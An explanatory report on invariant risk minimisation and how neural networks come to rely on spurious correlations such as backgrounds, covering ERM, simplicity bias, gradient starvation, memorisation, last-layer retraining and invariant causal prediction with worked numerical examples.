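# Invariant risk minimisation and spurious correlations

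## Spurious correlations and the way models are trained

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data from several sources. It aims to produce a model that uses only the input features whose relation to the correct answer is the same in every source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) as a remedy for spurious correlations, which are patterns that improve a model's predictions on the training data but cause errors on other data.

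"Invariant Risk Minimization" opens with the problem of telling pictures of cows from pictures of camels. People mostly photograph cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. A neural network trained on such pictures can reach a low error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

That thought experiment is based on measurements from 2018, when Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona tested recognition software on pictures from twenty camera traps, cameras fixed at one spot in the wild that take pictures automatically. Each camera's background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. The best algorithms of the time did very well on further pictures from the locations in their training data but poorly on pictures from new locations, especially at naming the species.

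Those results describe the systems of 2018, and recognition has improved considerably since. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on biological images and text, on 546 camera traps without any training at the site, as reported in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras but was between 50% and 80% at another 162. Training on a site's own past pictures did not reliably help. On the twenty cameras with individually listed results, plain retraining on everything collected so far lowered average accuracy on the next period's pictures from 75.8% to 53.2%. Backgrounds had changed with season and weather, but the mix of animals had also changed and some species had very few training pictures, so the drop cannot be attributed to background alone. A more careful training recipe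 brought the average to 82.2%.

### What ordinary training minimises

A model is a function f that turns an input X (a picture, a text) into a prediction of a target Y (the species, the star rating). The loss ℓ(f(x), y) is a number that measures how far the prediction for one example lies from the truth. The risk is the average loss over the whole distribution P from which the examples come:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

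Nobody knows P, so nobody can compute this average. What the developer has is a sample of n examples. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out the standard substitute in the early 1990s, which is to choose the function with the lowest average loss on the sample:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the ordinary way to train models. Older methods such as least squares are instances of it, as is most neural network training.

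The justification is a theorem about large samples. If n is large compared with the capacity of the model (roughly, how rich a set of functions it can implement), then the sample average is close to the true risk for all of those functions at once. The function that does best on the sample will then do nearly as well as possible on new examples. Vapnik derives this for examples drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. The theorem does not cover a model that is trained on one distribution and tested on another, as happens to the cow classifier on the beach.

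Developers usually pool their data, shuffle it, and split it into training and test sets, which also hides the problem. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that both sets would hold similar mixtures of writers. Shuffling satisfies the assumption that both sets come from the same distribution, but it erases the record of how the data differ between sources.

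Pooling and shuffling data from different sources hides differences that could expose a spurious correlation. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries, with green pasture in 80% of the cow pictures from the first and 90% of those from the second. Suppose also that camels stand in the desert at the same rates, and that each country supplies equal numbers of both animals. The rule "green means cow, beige means camel" is then right 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other. After pooling and shuffling, it is right about 85% of the time in both the training and test sets, so the test doesn't reveal that its accuracy varies by country. Suppose too that the pictures are somewhat blurry, and that a rule based on the animal's shape is right 85% of the time in both countries. The two rules then have the same score on the pooled data. Only the difference in the colour rule's accuracy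 between countries distinguishes them, and shuffling has removed that difference. Splitting the pooled data at random doesn't restore it, because each half has the same mixture of the two countries.

### Environments and the worst case

Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping the sources separate. Each source or condition of data collection is an environment, written e, with its own joint distribution Pᵉ(X, Y) of inputs and targets. Environments may differ in place, time, equipment or anything else about how the data were produced. For text, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of formal book reviews and informal tweets, which share a task but differ in vocabulary, style and local biases.

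Every environment has its own risk, Rᵉ(f), the average loss under Pᵉ. The quantity to minimise is then the largest of these risks:

R^OOD(f) = max Rᵉ(f), taken over all environments e in ℰ_all

OOD stands for out-of-distribution. The set ℰ_all contains every environment in which the model might have to work. The developer has data from only a few of them, the training environments ℰ_tr. Taking the maximum over environments makes this a severe standard. If the landscape rule is right 90% of the time in fifty countries and 10% of the time in a fifty-first, where camels graze on grass and cows stand on sand, its worst-case accuracy is 10%. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that a developer who cares only about the average over environments doesn't need a new method, since ERM already serves that purpose.

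A maximum over all environments means little unless researchers specify which environments to include. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, criticise much of the field on this point. No function can do well on every conceivable distribution, because every correlation fails in some distribution, so requiring correlations to hold everywhere would make all of them spurious. Yet Bell and Wang find that researchers rarely specify where they want a model to generalise.

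### Structural equations and interventions

Arjovsky and colleagues do specify it, and they borrow the language of causal inference to do so. A structural equation model is a list of recipes, one for each variable, in which each recipe computes the variable from its direct causes plus some random noise. Their small example has three:

X₁ ← noise with variance σ²
Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

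Here X₁ is a cause of the target Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Running the recipes in order produces one example, and repeating this many times produces a dataset. Changing X₁ changes Y, but changing X₂ by hand does not, even though X₂ and Y are strongly correlated in the data.

An intervention replaces one or more of the recipes, for instance by setting X₂ to a million regardless of Y. Each intervention produces a new distribution and therefore a new environment. Some interventions would make prediction hopeless, such as one that changes how Y depends on its causes, so Arjovsky and colleagues define ℰ_all as the set of environments produced by valid interventions. A valid intervention must leave the average value of Y given its direct causes unchanged, keep the noise in Y within a finite range, and create no loops in the causal arrows, but it may change anything else.

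In the example, a linear predictor that gives X₂ any weight has unbounded worst-case risk under squared error, because valid interventions can set X₂ to arbitrarily large values. Predicting Y by X₁ is better under the definition, since its only error is the noise in Y, which is bounded. But X₂ may well predict Y better in the training data, in which case ordinary training will rely on it.

Nobody can write down the causal recipes for pictures and text, because causes do not run from pixel to pixel or, in any useful sense, from word to word. Researchers usually assume that causes run between hidden variables, such as the animal and the landscape, and that the picture is some function of these. Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse a model of this kind, in which one group of hidden features has a fixed relation to the label and another has a relation that varies by environment. This makes the theory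 applicable to images in principle, but the true causal graph is almost always unknown, as Bell and Wang object, and somebody still has to decide which interventions a real test set should represent.

### Where spurious correlations come from

The same causal terms distinguish three ways a feature can come to predict a target without being what the developer wanted the model to use. Each has simple examples in text.

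A spurious correlation can arise from a common cause. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, consider a program that predicts from the text of a product review how many readers will vote it helpful. Suppose that people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothing, and that book buyers also vote reviews helpful more often. The type of product then influences both tone and votes, so a cheerful tone predicts votes without causing them. Changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the program's prediction. If books were rare in the training data but are common where the program is used, the strength of the link between tone and votes changes.

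Spurious correlations can also come from selection, the choice of which examples to keep. Veitch and colleagues imagine a collection of film reviews restricted to films with at least a hundred reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, then "horror" predicts a high rating within the collection, though it may not among all films.

The selection of training data has caused serious errors in the detection of abusive language. Abuse is rare in a random sample of tweets, so the makers of one widely used dataset searched for words likely to occur alongside it. Many of the tweets they found discussed whether women should be football commentators, and many of those were sexist. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, found "commentator" and "football" among the words most strongly associated with abuse in that dataset.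 They trained a classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football and sport. It flagged 70% as abusive, but they judged that at most 5% were.

The usual test, on held-out parts of the same dataset, would have missed this. The classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, out of 100) was 80.5 on that test, but between 53 and 62 on five other abuse datasets. Topic was not the only shortcut. Wiegand and colleagues traced 99% of the racist tweets in the original dataset to a single author, so a model could do well at detecting them by learning that person's style.

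In the remaining case, the target produces the feature. Suppose a film site prints "Critics' favourite" above every five-star review. The rating causes the phrase, and a model that predicts ratings will learn the phrase quickly. The model will be wrong on a site that prints the same words above sponsored films. Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRM against all three origins and created a feature of this sort by inserting marker words that usually agreed with the label.

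How to deal with a spurious correlation depends on its origin and on whether the input causes the target or the target causes the input. A review's text causes its helpful votes, but a reviewer's opinion of a film, which the star rating records, causes the text. Researchers call the second kind of task anti-causal. Veitch and colleagues studied models that ignore an irrelevant attribute, such as tone or genre. When the text causes the target and the unwanted link comes from a common cause, such a model's predictions must be statistically independent of the attribute. In anti-causal tasks, and in some cases where the link comes from how the examples were selected, the predictions must instead be independent of the attribute among examples with the same target value. The two conditions are generally incompatible, and enforcing the wrong one may leave the shortcut in place or discard useful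 information.

### Two meanings of "spurious"

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link between the two variables. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, attributes such correlations to coincidence or to an outside variable that confounds the two. *Spawrious* (2023), an image-classification benchmark, starts from features that neither cause the class nor are caused by it. By the statistical definition, the phrase "Critics' favourite" is not spurious, since the rating produced it. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word for this reason and call the unreliable features in their model "environmental". The label generates these features, so their correlation with it is genuine, however much it varies from place to place.

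Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. Unlike the causal definition, this one counts "critics' favourite" as spurious, because its link to the rating is causal but unstable. Bell and Wang use the tides to illustrate the reverse case, a correlation that is stable but not causal. Tidal range and the brightness of the night are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but the relation lasts, and one could predict tides fairly well from the brightness of the night.

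Machine-learning researchers seldom use the statistical sense of "spurious". Of 287 papers that Bell and Wang reviewed, 12 relied on a causal definition, while 126 called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise. Papers also appealed to relevance to the task (104), social harm (80) or what a human would use (53), and some combined several of these criteria. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide which correlations are spurious. For example, whether a program may use a film's genre to predict a reviewer's sentiment depends on what the program is for.

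Context can also be useful, and *Spawrious* notes that people use it too. Its effect on current systems varies. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) compared how well two models that take both images and text recognise objects with and without the surrounding scene. Removing the background raised LLaVA's accuracy from 62% to 71% but lowered InternVL's from 91% to 76%.

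From here on, this report uses "spurious" in the stability sense. A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the target in the training data, but there is no reason to expect the same relation elsewhere. A stable feature has the same relation to the target in every environment of interest. Causation matters to this definition only insofar as it helps identify which relations will last. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the choice of environments. Green pasture may be a stable sign of a cow for a camera that stays on one farm, but a spurious one in an archive of photographs from every continent.

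## Why ordinary training relies on the context

A cow classifier can come to depend on the pasture for two reasons. In a blurry picture, the animal's shape may not be enough to identify it, and the pasture provides extra information. The goal of low average error fully explains this reliance. But it doesn't explain why networks also depend on the background in clear pictures, where the shape alone would always give the right answer, so researchers have looked for the cause in how networks learn.

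### When the stable feature is noisy

The three-variable example from the previous section, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, makes the point in numbers. Arjovsky and colleagues work out the least-squares predictor that uses both variables:

Ŷ = X₁ · 1/(σ² + 1) + X₂ · σ²/(σ² + 1)

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, so the weights on the spurious variable X₂ are 0.91 and 0.95 respectively. Relying on X₂ is correct under ERM's objective, which is to minimise expected error on the training distribution. With σ² = 10, predicting from X₁ alone gives an expected squared error of 10, and using both variables reduces it to 0.91. More data would only make the estimates of the same weights more precise.

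*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) reduces the problem to two yes-or-no features, one stable and one a shortcut. If the shortcut agrees with the label even slightly more often than the stable feature does, on average over the training environments, then logistic regression with a penalty on large weights follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree. In Li's simulation, the stable feature is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. A learner that picks whichever feature predicts better in training has at least a 99% chance of picking the shortcut once it has 600 examples, so here too more data makes the shortcut more likely to be chosen.

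Whether this choice does harm depends on the test environment. Li's model errs on 65% of examples when the shortcut is right 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the error falls to 15%, lower than that of a model using the stable feature. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off for regression with many variables, in which relying on the spurious feature can lower the error on data that resemble the training data.

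Removing this kind of reliance on the context requires a different training objective. A better optimiser or a different network won't help, because relying on the context reduces the training loss that ERM minimises. Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST, their main test of IRM, to create this problem by making colour predict the noisy labels better than the digit's shape does.

### When the stable feature would suffice

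The standard test for the other situation is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of places, as described in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training pictures the background matches the bird, and only 56 pictures show a waterbird on land. Every picture shows the bird, so the information needed for the task is always present.

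A ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, was trained until it classified every training picture correctly. Its average accuracy on new pictures was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, was 60.0%.

This result is harder to explain than it looks. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) reduces the cow problem to four points on a plane. One axis is the animal's shape (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and the other is the background (+1 for grass, −1 for sand). The paper then analyses the max-margin classifier, the straight boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training points. Given unlimited time, gradient descent, which lowers the loss by adjusting the weights in small steps, approaches this boundary under fairly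 general conditions. For the four points, the max-margin classifier ignores the background even if 99% of the cows stand on grass, because it depends only on where the points are, not on how many examples share each position.

Li's model gives the same result. If the stable feature predicts the label perfectly, training gives the shortcut some weight, but always less than the stable feature, and the classifier makes no errors in any environment. So the simplest models predict that ordinary training will succeed on clear pictures. Something they leave out must explain why it fails on Waterbirds, and there are several candidates.

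### Simplicity bias

Networks trained by gradient descent tend to settle on simple functions. Researchers had mostly credited this simplicity bias with helping networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) describe its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. A feature needs one piece if a single threshold separates its positive and negative examples, and four if they alternate in five bands.

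In one study, researchers trained networks on artificial data in which one threshold feature and up to 249 banded features each determined the label completely. To find out which features a network used, they replaced a feature's values with random ones from other examples. Accuracy fell to chance when they randomised the threshold feature, but did not change when they randomised all 249 banded features at once. Yet the networks learned the banded features well when the threshold feature was absent.

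In another experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. Four standard image networks again relied on the digit alone, although a network trained on just the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy.

In one experiment, the threshold feature was right only 95% of the time while every banded feature was right 100% of the time. Fully connected networks still used only the threshold feature and scored about 95% on new data. Their accuracy on the training data was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had fitted most of the exceptions one by one instead of switching to a feature with no exceptions. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings didn't change this.

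All of this evidence comes from constructed data. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that the spurious features in real pictures are the simple ones, which is plausible for a green background. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) argue that studies have relied on partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a feature. They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends the theory to nonlinear two-layer networks under standard training. XOR is a rule in which the label depends on whether two inputs agree, so neither input is informative alone.

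*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) offers an account of when networks stop preferring the simpler rule. It treats learning as compression, where the best rule minimises the total bits needed to describe the rule itself and the labels given the rule. Suppose that the background rule takes 10 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, and that the shape rule takes 1,000 bits and is always right. The background rule leaves about 0.29 bits of uncertainty per label, so the shape rule gives the shorter total description after roughly 3,500 examples. On this account, more data can lead a network to drop a simple shortcut. More data can also lead it to adopt a complicated but unreliable cue whose description would be too long to be worthwhile on a small dataset. In tests on partly synthetic data, networks switched between features in the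 order that the theory predicts.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism for simplicity bias, which describes what networks end up learning. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

Most classifiers are trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For each example, the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's score for the correct label (its logit) has size 1 − p. At the start of training, when p is about 0.5, the gradient's size is also about 0.5. Once the model has used the green background to raise p to 0.99 for a cow on grass, the gradient's size is 0.01, about fifty times smaller. The picture still contains a cow's shape, but training on it now does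 little to teach the model to use that shape.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines this effect. One feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified, linearised network whenever two features differ in strength and the training examples mix them slightly. In a small experiment, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates of points on a plane. After the points were shifted slightly, a straight boundary could just separate them along the horizontal axis, and the network stopped using the vertical coordinate. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual forms of regularisation made no difference.

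If gradient starvation is the cause, keeping the network from becoming too confident should help, because the examples would keep supplying gradient. The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, therefore penalises large outputs instead of large weights. It was tested on predicting hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men make up only 0.85% of the training pictures. Compared with ordinary training, spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the worst group from 40.35% to 83.24%, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, though the version of the penalty used on CelebA had four settings to tune.

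*Gradient Starvation* also gives the analogy of a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can get every position in the book right by learning to find the arrows, and training then does nothing to make it learn chess.

### Geometric and statistical skews

Nagarajan and colleagues wanted to explain why training relies on the context even when the stable feature is simple, so they studied the easiest possible tasks. In these tasks, the stable feature determines the label through a straight boundary, and the context takes two values. They found two ways training can fail that do not appear in the four-point example.

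One reason is geometric skew. The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. On real images, these weights have to grow as the number of examples grows. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this growth on handwritten digits and small photographs. They do not fully explain it, but they suspect that larger samples contain more hard cases. Because of this growth, fitting all the pictures by shape takes large weights. Fitting the many typical pictures by background, and using shape only for the few exceptions, takes much smaller weights, so the max-margin classifier favours this shortcut.

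Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the pictures. If the background has the value +1 or −1, the weight that the max-margin classifier gives it lies between two bounds:

1 − 2√r ≤ background weight ≤ 1/r − 1

When there are few exceptions to the correlation, r is small. At r = 0.04, the background weight is at least 0.6, so swapping the background lowers an example's score by at least 1.2, which is enough to turn a correct score of 1 into an error. As the correlation weakens, r approaches 1 and the upper bound forces the background weight towards zero.

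The other failure, statistical skew, arises because training stops before gradient descent converges. On the four points, the max-margin classifier ignores the background, but gradient descent takes extremely long to reach it. The first steps move the background weight in proportion to 2p − 1, where p is the share of examples in which the background agrees with the label. With p = 0.95, that factor is 0.9. Later steps correct this slowly because the gradients have shrunk by then. The background's influence relative to that of the stable feature decays like 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it requires squaring t, for example from a thousand steps to a million. The decay is even slower for stronger correlations.

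To separate this effect from the geometric one, Nagarajan and colleagues made a dataset with equal numbers of typical pictures and exceptions, then duplicated the typical ones until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. Copies don't change the geometry, but networks trained on the unbalanced version relied more on the spurious feature, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs.

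*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that early training of a linearised network favours the spurious feature if its strength times the same factor, 2p − 1, exceeds the strength of the stable feature. At 95% agreement the factor is 0.9, so training would initially favour a background only about 11% stronger than the shape.

Nagarajan and colleagues also prove that linear models on these easy tasks don't rely on the context when neither skew is present, so the two skews fully explain the failure in this setting. They expect deep networks to fail in additional ways on harder tasks, and they doubt that a single remedy will fix every kind of failure.

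### Simple patterns and memorised exceptions

Suppose a training set has 100 pictures of cows, 95 of them on grass, and 100 pictures of camels, 95 of them on sand. Early in training, the network learns the rule "green means cow, beige means camel", which is right for 190 of the 200 pictures. Those 190 soon contribute very little gradient. The remaining loss comes from the five cows on sand and the five camels on grass.

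The network could remove that loss by learning what a cow looks like, or by attaching the right label to something peculiar to each of the ten pictures, such as a fence post or a smudge on the lens. Either way, the training error reaches zero. A network that memorises these details still scores about 95% on a random test split, but it gets new cows on beaches wrong because the details aren't there.

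David Lopez-Paz, who co-wrote the IRM paper, puts forward the same hypothesis in *The Invariance Principle* (2026) and *Against All Likelihood* (2026). He proposes that systems which minimise training error generally "quickly learn a simplistic pattern that addresses the majority of training examples" (*Against All Likelihood*) and memorise the minority that contradicts it.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki, Lopez-Paz and colleagues, 2024) had already given a formal version. Its examples contain a stable feature, a context that agrees with the label 90% of the time and is five times as prominent, and, optionally, random details unique to each example. Without the random details, the model first learns to use the context, then shifts to the stable feature, which also predicts the label in the 10% of examples where the context is wrong. With the random details, the model uses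 them to fit those exceptions and never shifts. A theorem for linear models confirms both outcomes in the limit of many examples and very weak regularisation. When the random details are present, the model predicts the label from the context on practically every new example.

A spurious correlation may be harmless if the model cannot memorise. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) makes a similar argument about gradient starvation. Once the model fits the typical examples using the shortcut, most of the remaining gradient comes from the exceptions, and in a capable model this can be enough to overcome the simplicity bias.

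Bayat and colleagues also tested a remedy that raises the loss on examples a second model gets wrong when it hasn't trained on them. The second model can't have memorised these examples, so its errors help identify exceptions. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 90.5% on CelebA.

The hypothesis is probably too strong as a description of real networks, as the original Waterbirds experiments suggest. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training early, the network's accuracy on the worst group was only 7.1% in the training data and 6.7% in the test data. This is consistent with a network that has learned the background and little else, although waterbirds are also the rarer class, which would lower accuracy on this group too. Full training raised the figures to 100% and 60.0%. Pure memorisation would have left test accuracy near 6.7%, so the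 network must have learned a good deal about birds after that early point.

### Larger models

Larger networks can memorise more, which suggests that they might do worse on the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that they did, but with a training method that gave each group the same total weight in the loss, so that the 56 waterbirds on land counted as much as the thousands of landbirds on land. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, and the largest ones exceeded 60%. On Waterbirds, where they varied the size of a simple classifier on top of a fixed network, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and no model large enough to fit all the training data got below 42.4%. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

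Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models favour whichever solution requires the least memorisation. Suppose that the pictures are blurry and a shape rule fails on 20 of every 100 cows, while a background rule fails on 5. A small model can't memorise any of these exceptions, so it uses shape to keep its loss low on the heavily weighted cows that the background rule gets wrong. A large model can reach zero loss with either rule by memorising the exceptions, at which point the weights on the groups no longer matter. It uses the background rule because that leaves fewer cows to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models.

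The explanation implies that discarding typical examples should help, and it does. Cutting every group in CelebA down to the size of the smallest left 3.4% of the data, and a large network trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%.

Larger models don't necessarily rely more on shortcuts. Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group results at every size when they trained without the extra weight on rare groups. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) examined ordinary training across several families of image and text networks. Larger networks trained from scratch did no worse on the rare groups than smaller ones. Larger networks pretrained on other data did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, but not on CelebA. Pham and colleagues advise developers who don't know the groups to use larger pretrained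 models. The networks in both studies are tiny by current standards, but the later result is more relevant to current practice because most developers now start from a large pretrained model.

### Learned but outweighed

These accounts leave open how well a network that relies on the background can also recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by removing the background. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land, so the background alone was enough to predict the label. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures, but 94% on the same birds against plain grey. A network trained only on grey backgrounds reached 95.5%.

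The representation contained the bird features, but the background outweighed them in the final prediction. The problem was therefore in the classifier w more than in the representation Φ. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the representation from ordinary training, discarded the last layer, and fitted a new one on a small set of pictures in which all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. They did the same for CelebA and for two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are a shortcut for predicting contradiction. In CivilComments, the task is to detect toxic comments, and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions.

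| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | Worst-group accuracy, new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. The Waterbirds result was slightly better than the 91.4% reached by a method that uses the group label of every training picture throughout training. The gains were smaller on text than on images.

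These findings also qualify the claim that networks ignore complex features completely. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with a digit above a second picture, using the digit as the shortcut. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the network got 0% of the mismatched pictures right, as Shah and colleagues would expect. A new last layer could still recover the second picture's class with high accuracy if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When the digit was right only 99% of the time, recovery was almost perfect for vehicles too. In these tests, the stable feature was missing from the representation only when the shortcut was perfect and much simpler than the stable feature.

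The Waterbirds networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so they probably had good bird features before training on Waterbirds. The digit experiments used no pretraining, so it can't be the whole explanation. The balanced set is a more practical limitation, because somebody has to know that the background is the problem and label enough pictures by background to break the correlation. IRM needs only environments in which the strength of the correlation varies, and nobody has to identify the spurious feature.

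## The invariance principle and the IRM objective

IRM adapts an idea from causal inference. If the direct causes of a variable determine it in the same way everywhere, its relation to those causes is the same in data from every environment. A researcher who doesn't know the causes can therefore look for them by checking which relations hold in every environment.

### Invariant causal prediction

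Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). It works on data in a table, with one column for the target Y and one for each candidate predictor. The main assumption is that some set S* of the predictors satisfies the same equation in every environment:

Y = g(X_S*, ε)

Here X_S* stands for the predictors in S*, and ε is random noise independent of them. The function g and the noise distribution must be the same in every environment, but the predictors may have any distribution. The direct causes of Y meet this condition if no environment interferes with Y itself and no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes.

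For every subset of the predictors, ICP fits a regression and tests whether the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values of Y, have the same distribution in every environment. It discards the subsets that fail and reports only the variables that all the remaining subsets share. With tests at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every reported variable belongs to S*, because S* passes its own test with at least that probability, and when it passes, any variable shared by all the remaining subsets must be in S*.

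Peters and colleagues applied ICP to gene knock-out experiments, treating the ordinary measurements as one environment and the knock-out data as another. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied more in the knock-out data, so the empty set of predictors failed the invariance test. Conditioning on the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, left no significant difference between the environments, which made the second gene a plausible cause of the first.

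ICP is conservative. With only one environment, the empty subset passes, so ICP returns no causes. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that it can identify all the direct causes if, for example, every predictor has an environment in which an intervention shifts only that predictor. Gu, Fang and colleagues point out in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) that ICP easily ends up with the empty set when there are too few interventions.

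It is also slow, since 30 predictors have more than a billion subsets. Screening out weak predictors first helps, but a method that is fast in all cases probably doesn't exist. Gu and colleagues prove that merely deciding whether a non-empty invariant subset exists is NP-hard, even for linear models with two environments and unlimited data. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also efficiently solve many other problems that most computer scientists believe have no efficient solution.

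### From columns to pixels and words

Selecting columns makes sense only if each column means the same thing in every row, and pixels don't meet this condition. The pixel at the centre of a photograph may show a cow's flank in one picture and the sky in the next, so a fixed subset of pixels is unlikely to have a stable relation to the label. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) adds that pixels constitute the features of an image, as atoms constitute a table, rather than causing them. Changing the cow's shape therefore requires changing the pixels.

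Words raise a similar difficulty, since "great" is praise in "a great film" but not in "a great disappointment". *Deep Causal Learning* (2022) lists both pixels and the words of a text as low-level, non-causal variables.

With such data, researchers have to construct the causal variables, as *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) argues. IRM attempts this with the representation Φ, which can compute features from the whole input. Choosing a subset of columns is the special case in which Φ copies some columns and drops the rest.

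### Example 1 in numbers

Arjovsky and colleagues motivate their objective with the three-variable model from the previous sections, which they call Example 1. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

A least-squares regression on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments, because Y is X₁ plus independent noise. In a regression on X₂ alone, the coefficient is the covariance of X₂ and Y divided by the variance of X₂, which is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1) and therefore depends on σ².

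In a regression on both, each input acts as an estimate of Y. X₁ differs from Y by noise of variance σ², and X₂ by noise of variance 1. The best combination weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its noise variance, which yields the weights from the previous section, 1/(σ² + 1) for X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X₂. (The 2019 paper prints σ in these fractions where σ² is meant; Lopez-Paz has the square in his 2026 restatement.)

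| Inputs | Coefficients at σ² = 10 | Coefficients at σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on X₁ alone is the same in both environments. The other regressions can fail in new environments, even if nobody intervenes on X₂. In an environment with σ² = 0.1, the regression with weights 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂ has an expected squared error of 0.83, compared with 0.1 for the regression on X₁ alone.

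### Why other methods miss the invariant rule

ERM pools the data, which produces a compromise between the two environments. With equal amounts of data from each, the weights are 0.06 on X₁ and 0.94 on X₂, the same as for a single environment with σ² = 15.

Robust optimisation minimises the largest error over the training environments instead of the average. In Example 1, no linear predictor has a smaller error at σ² = 20 than at σ² = 10, so this method returns the best weights for σ² = 20, which are 0.05 and 0.95. Some versions subtract a baseline from each environment's error so that the noisiest one doesn't dominate. If the baseline is the variance of Y, the environment with σ² = 10 determines the weights, which are then 0.09 and 0.91.

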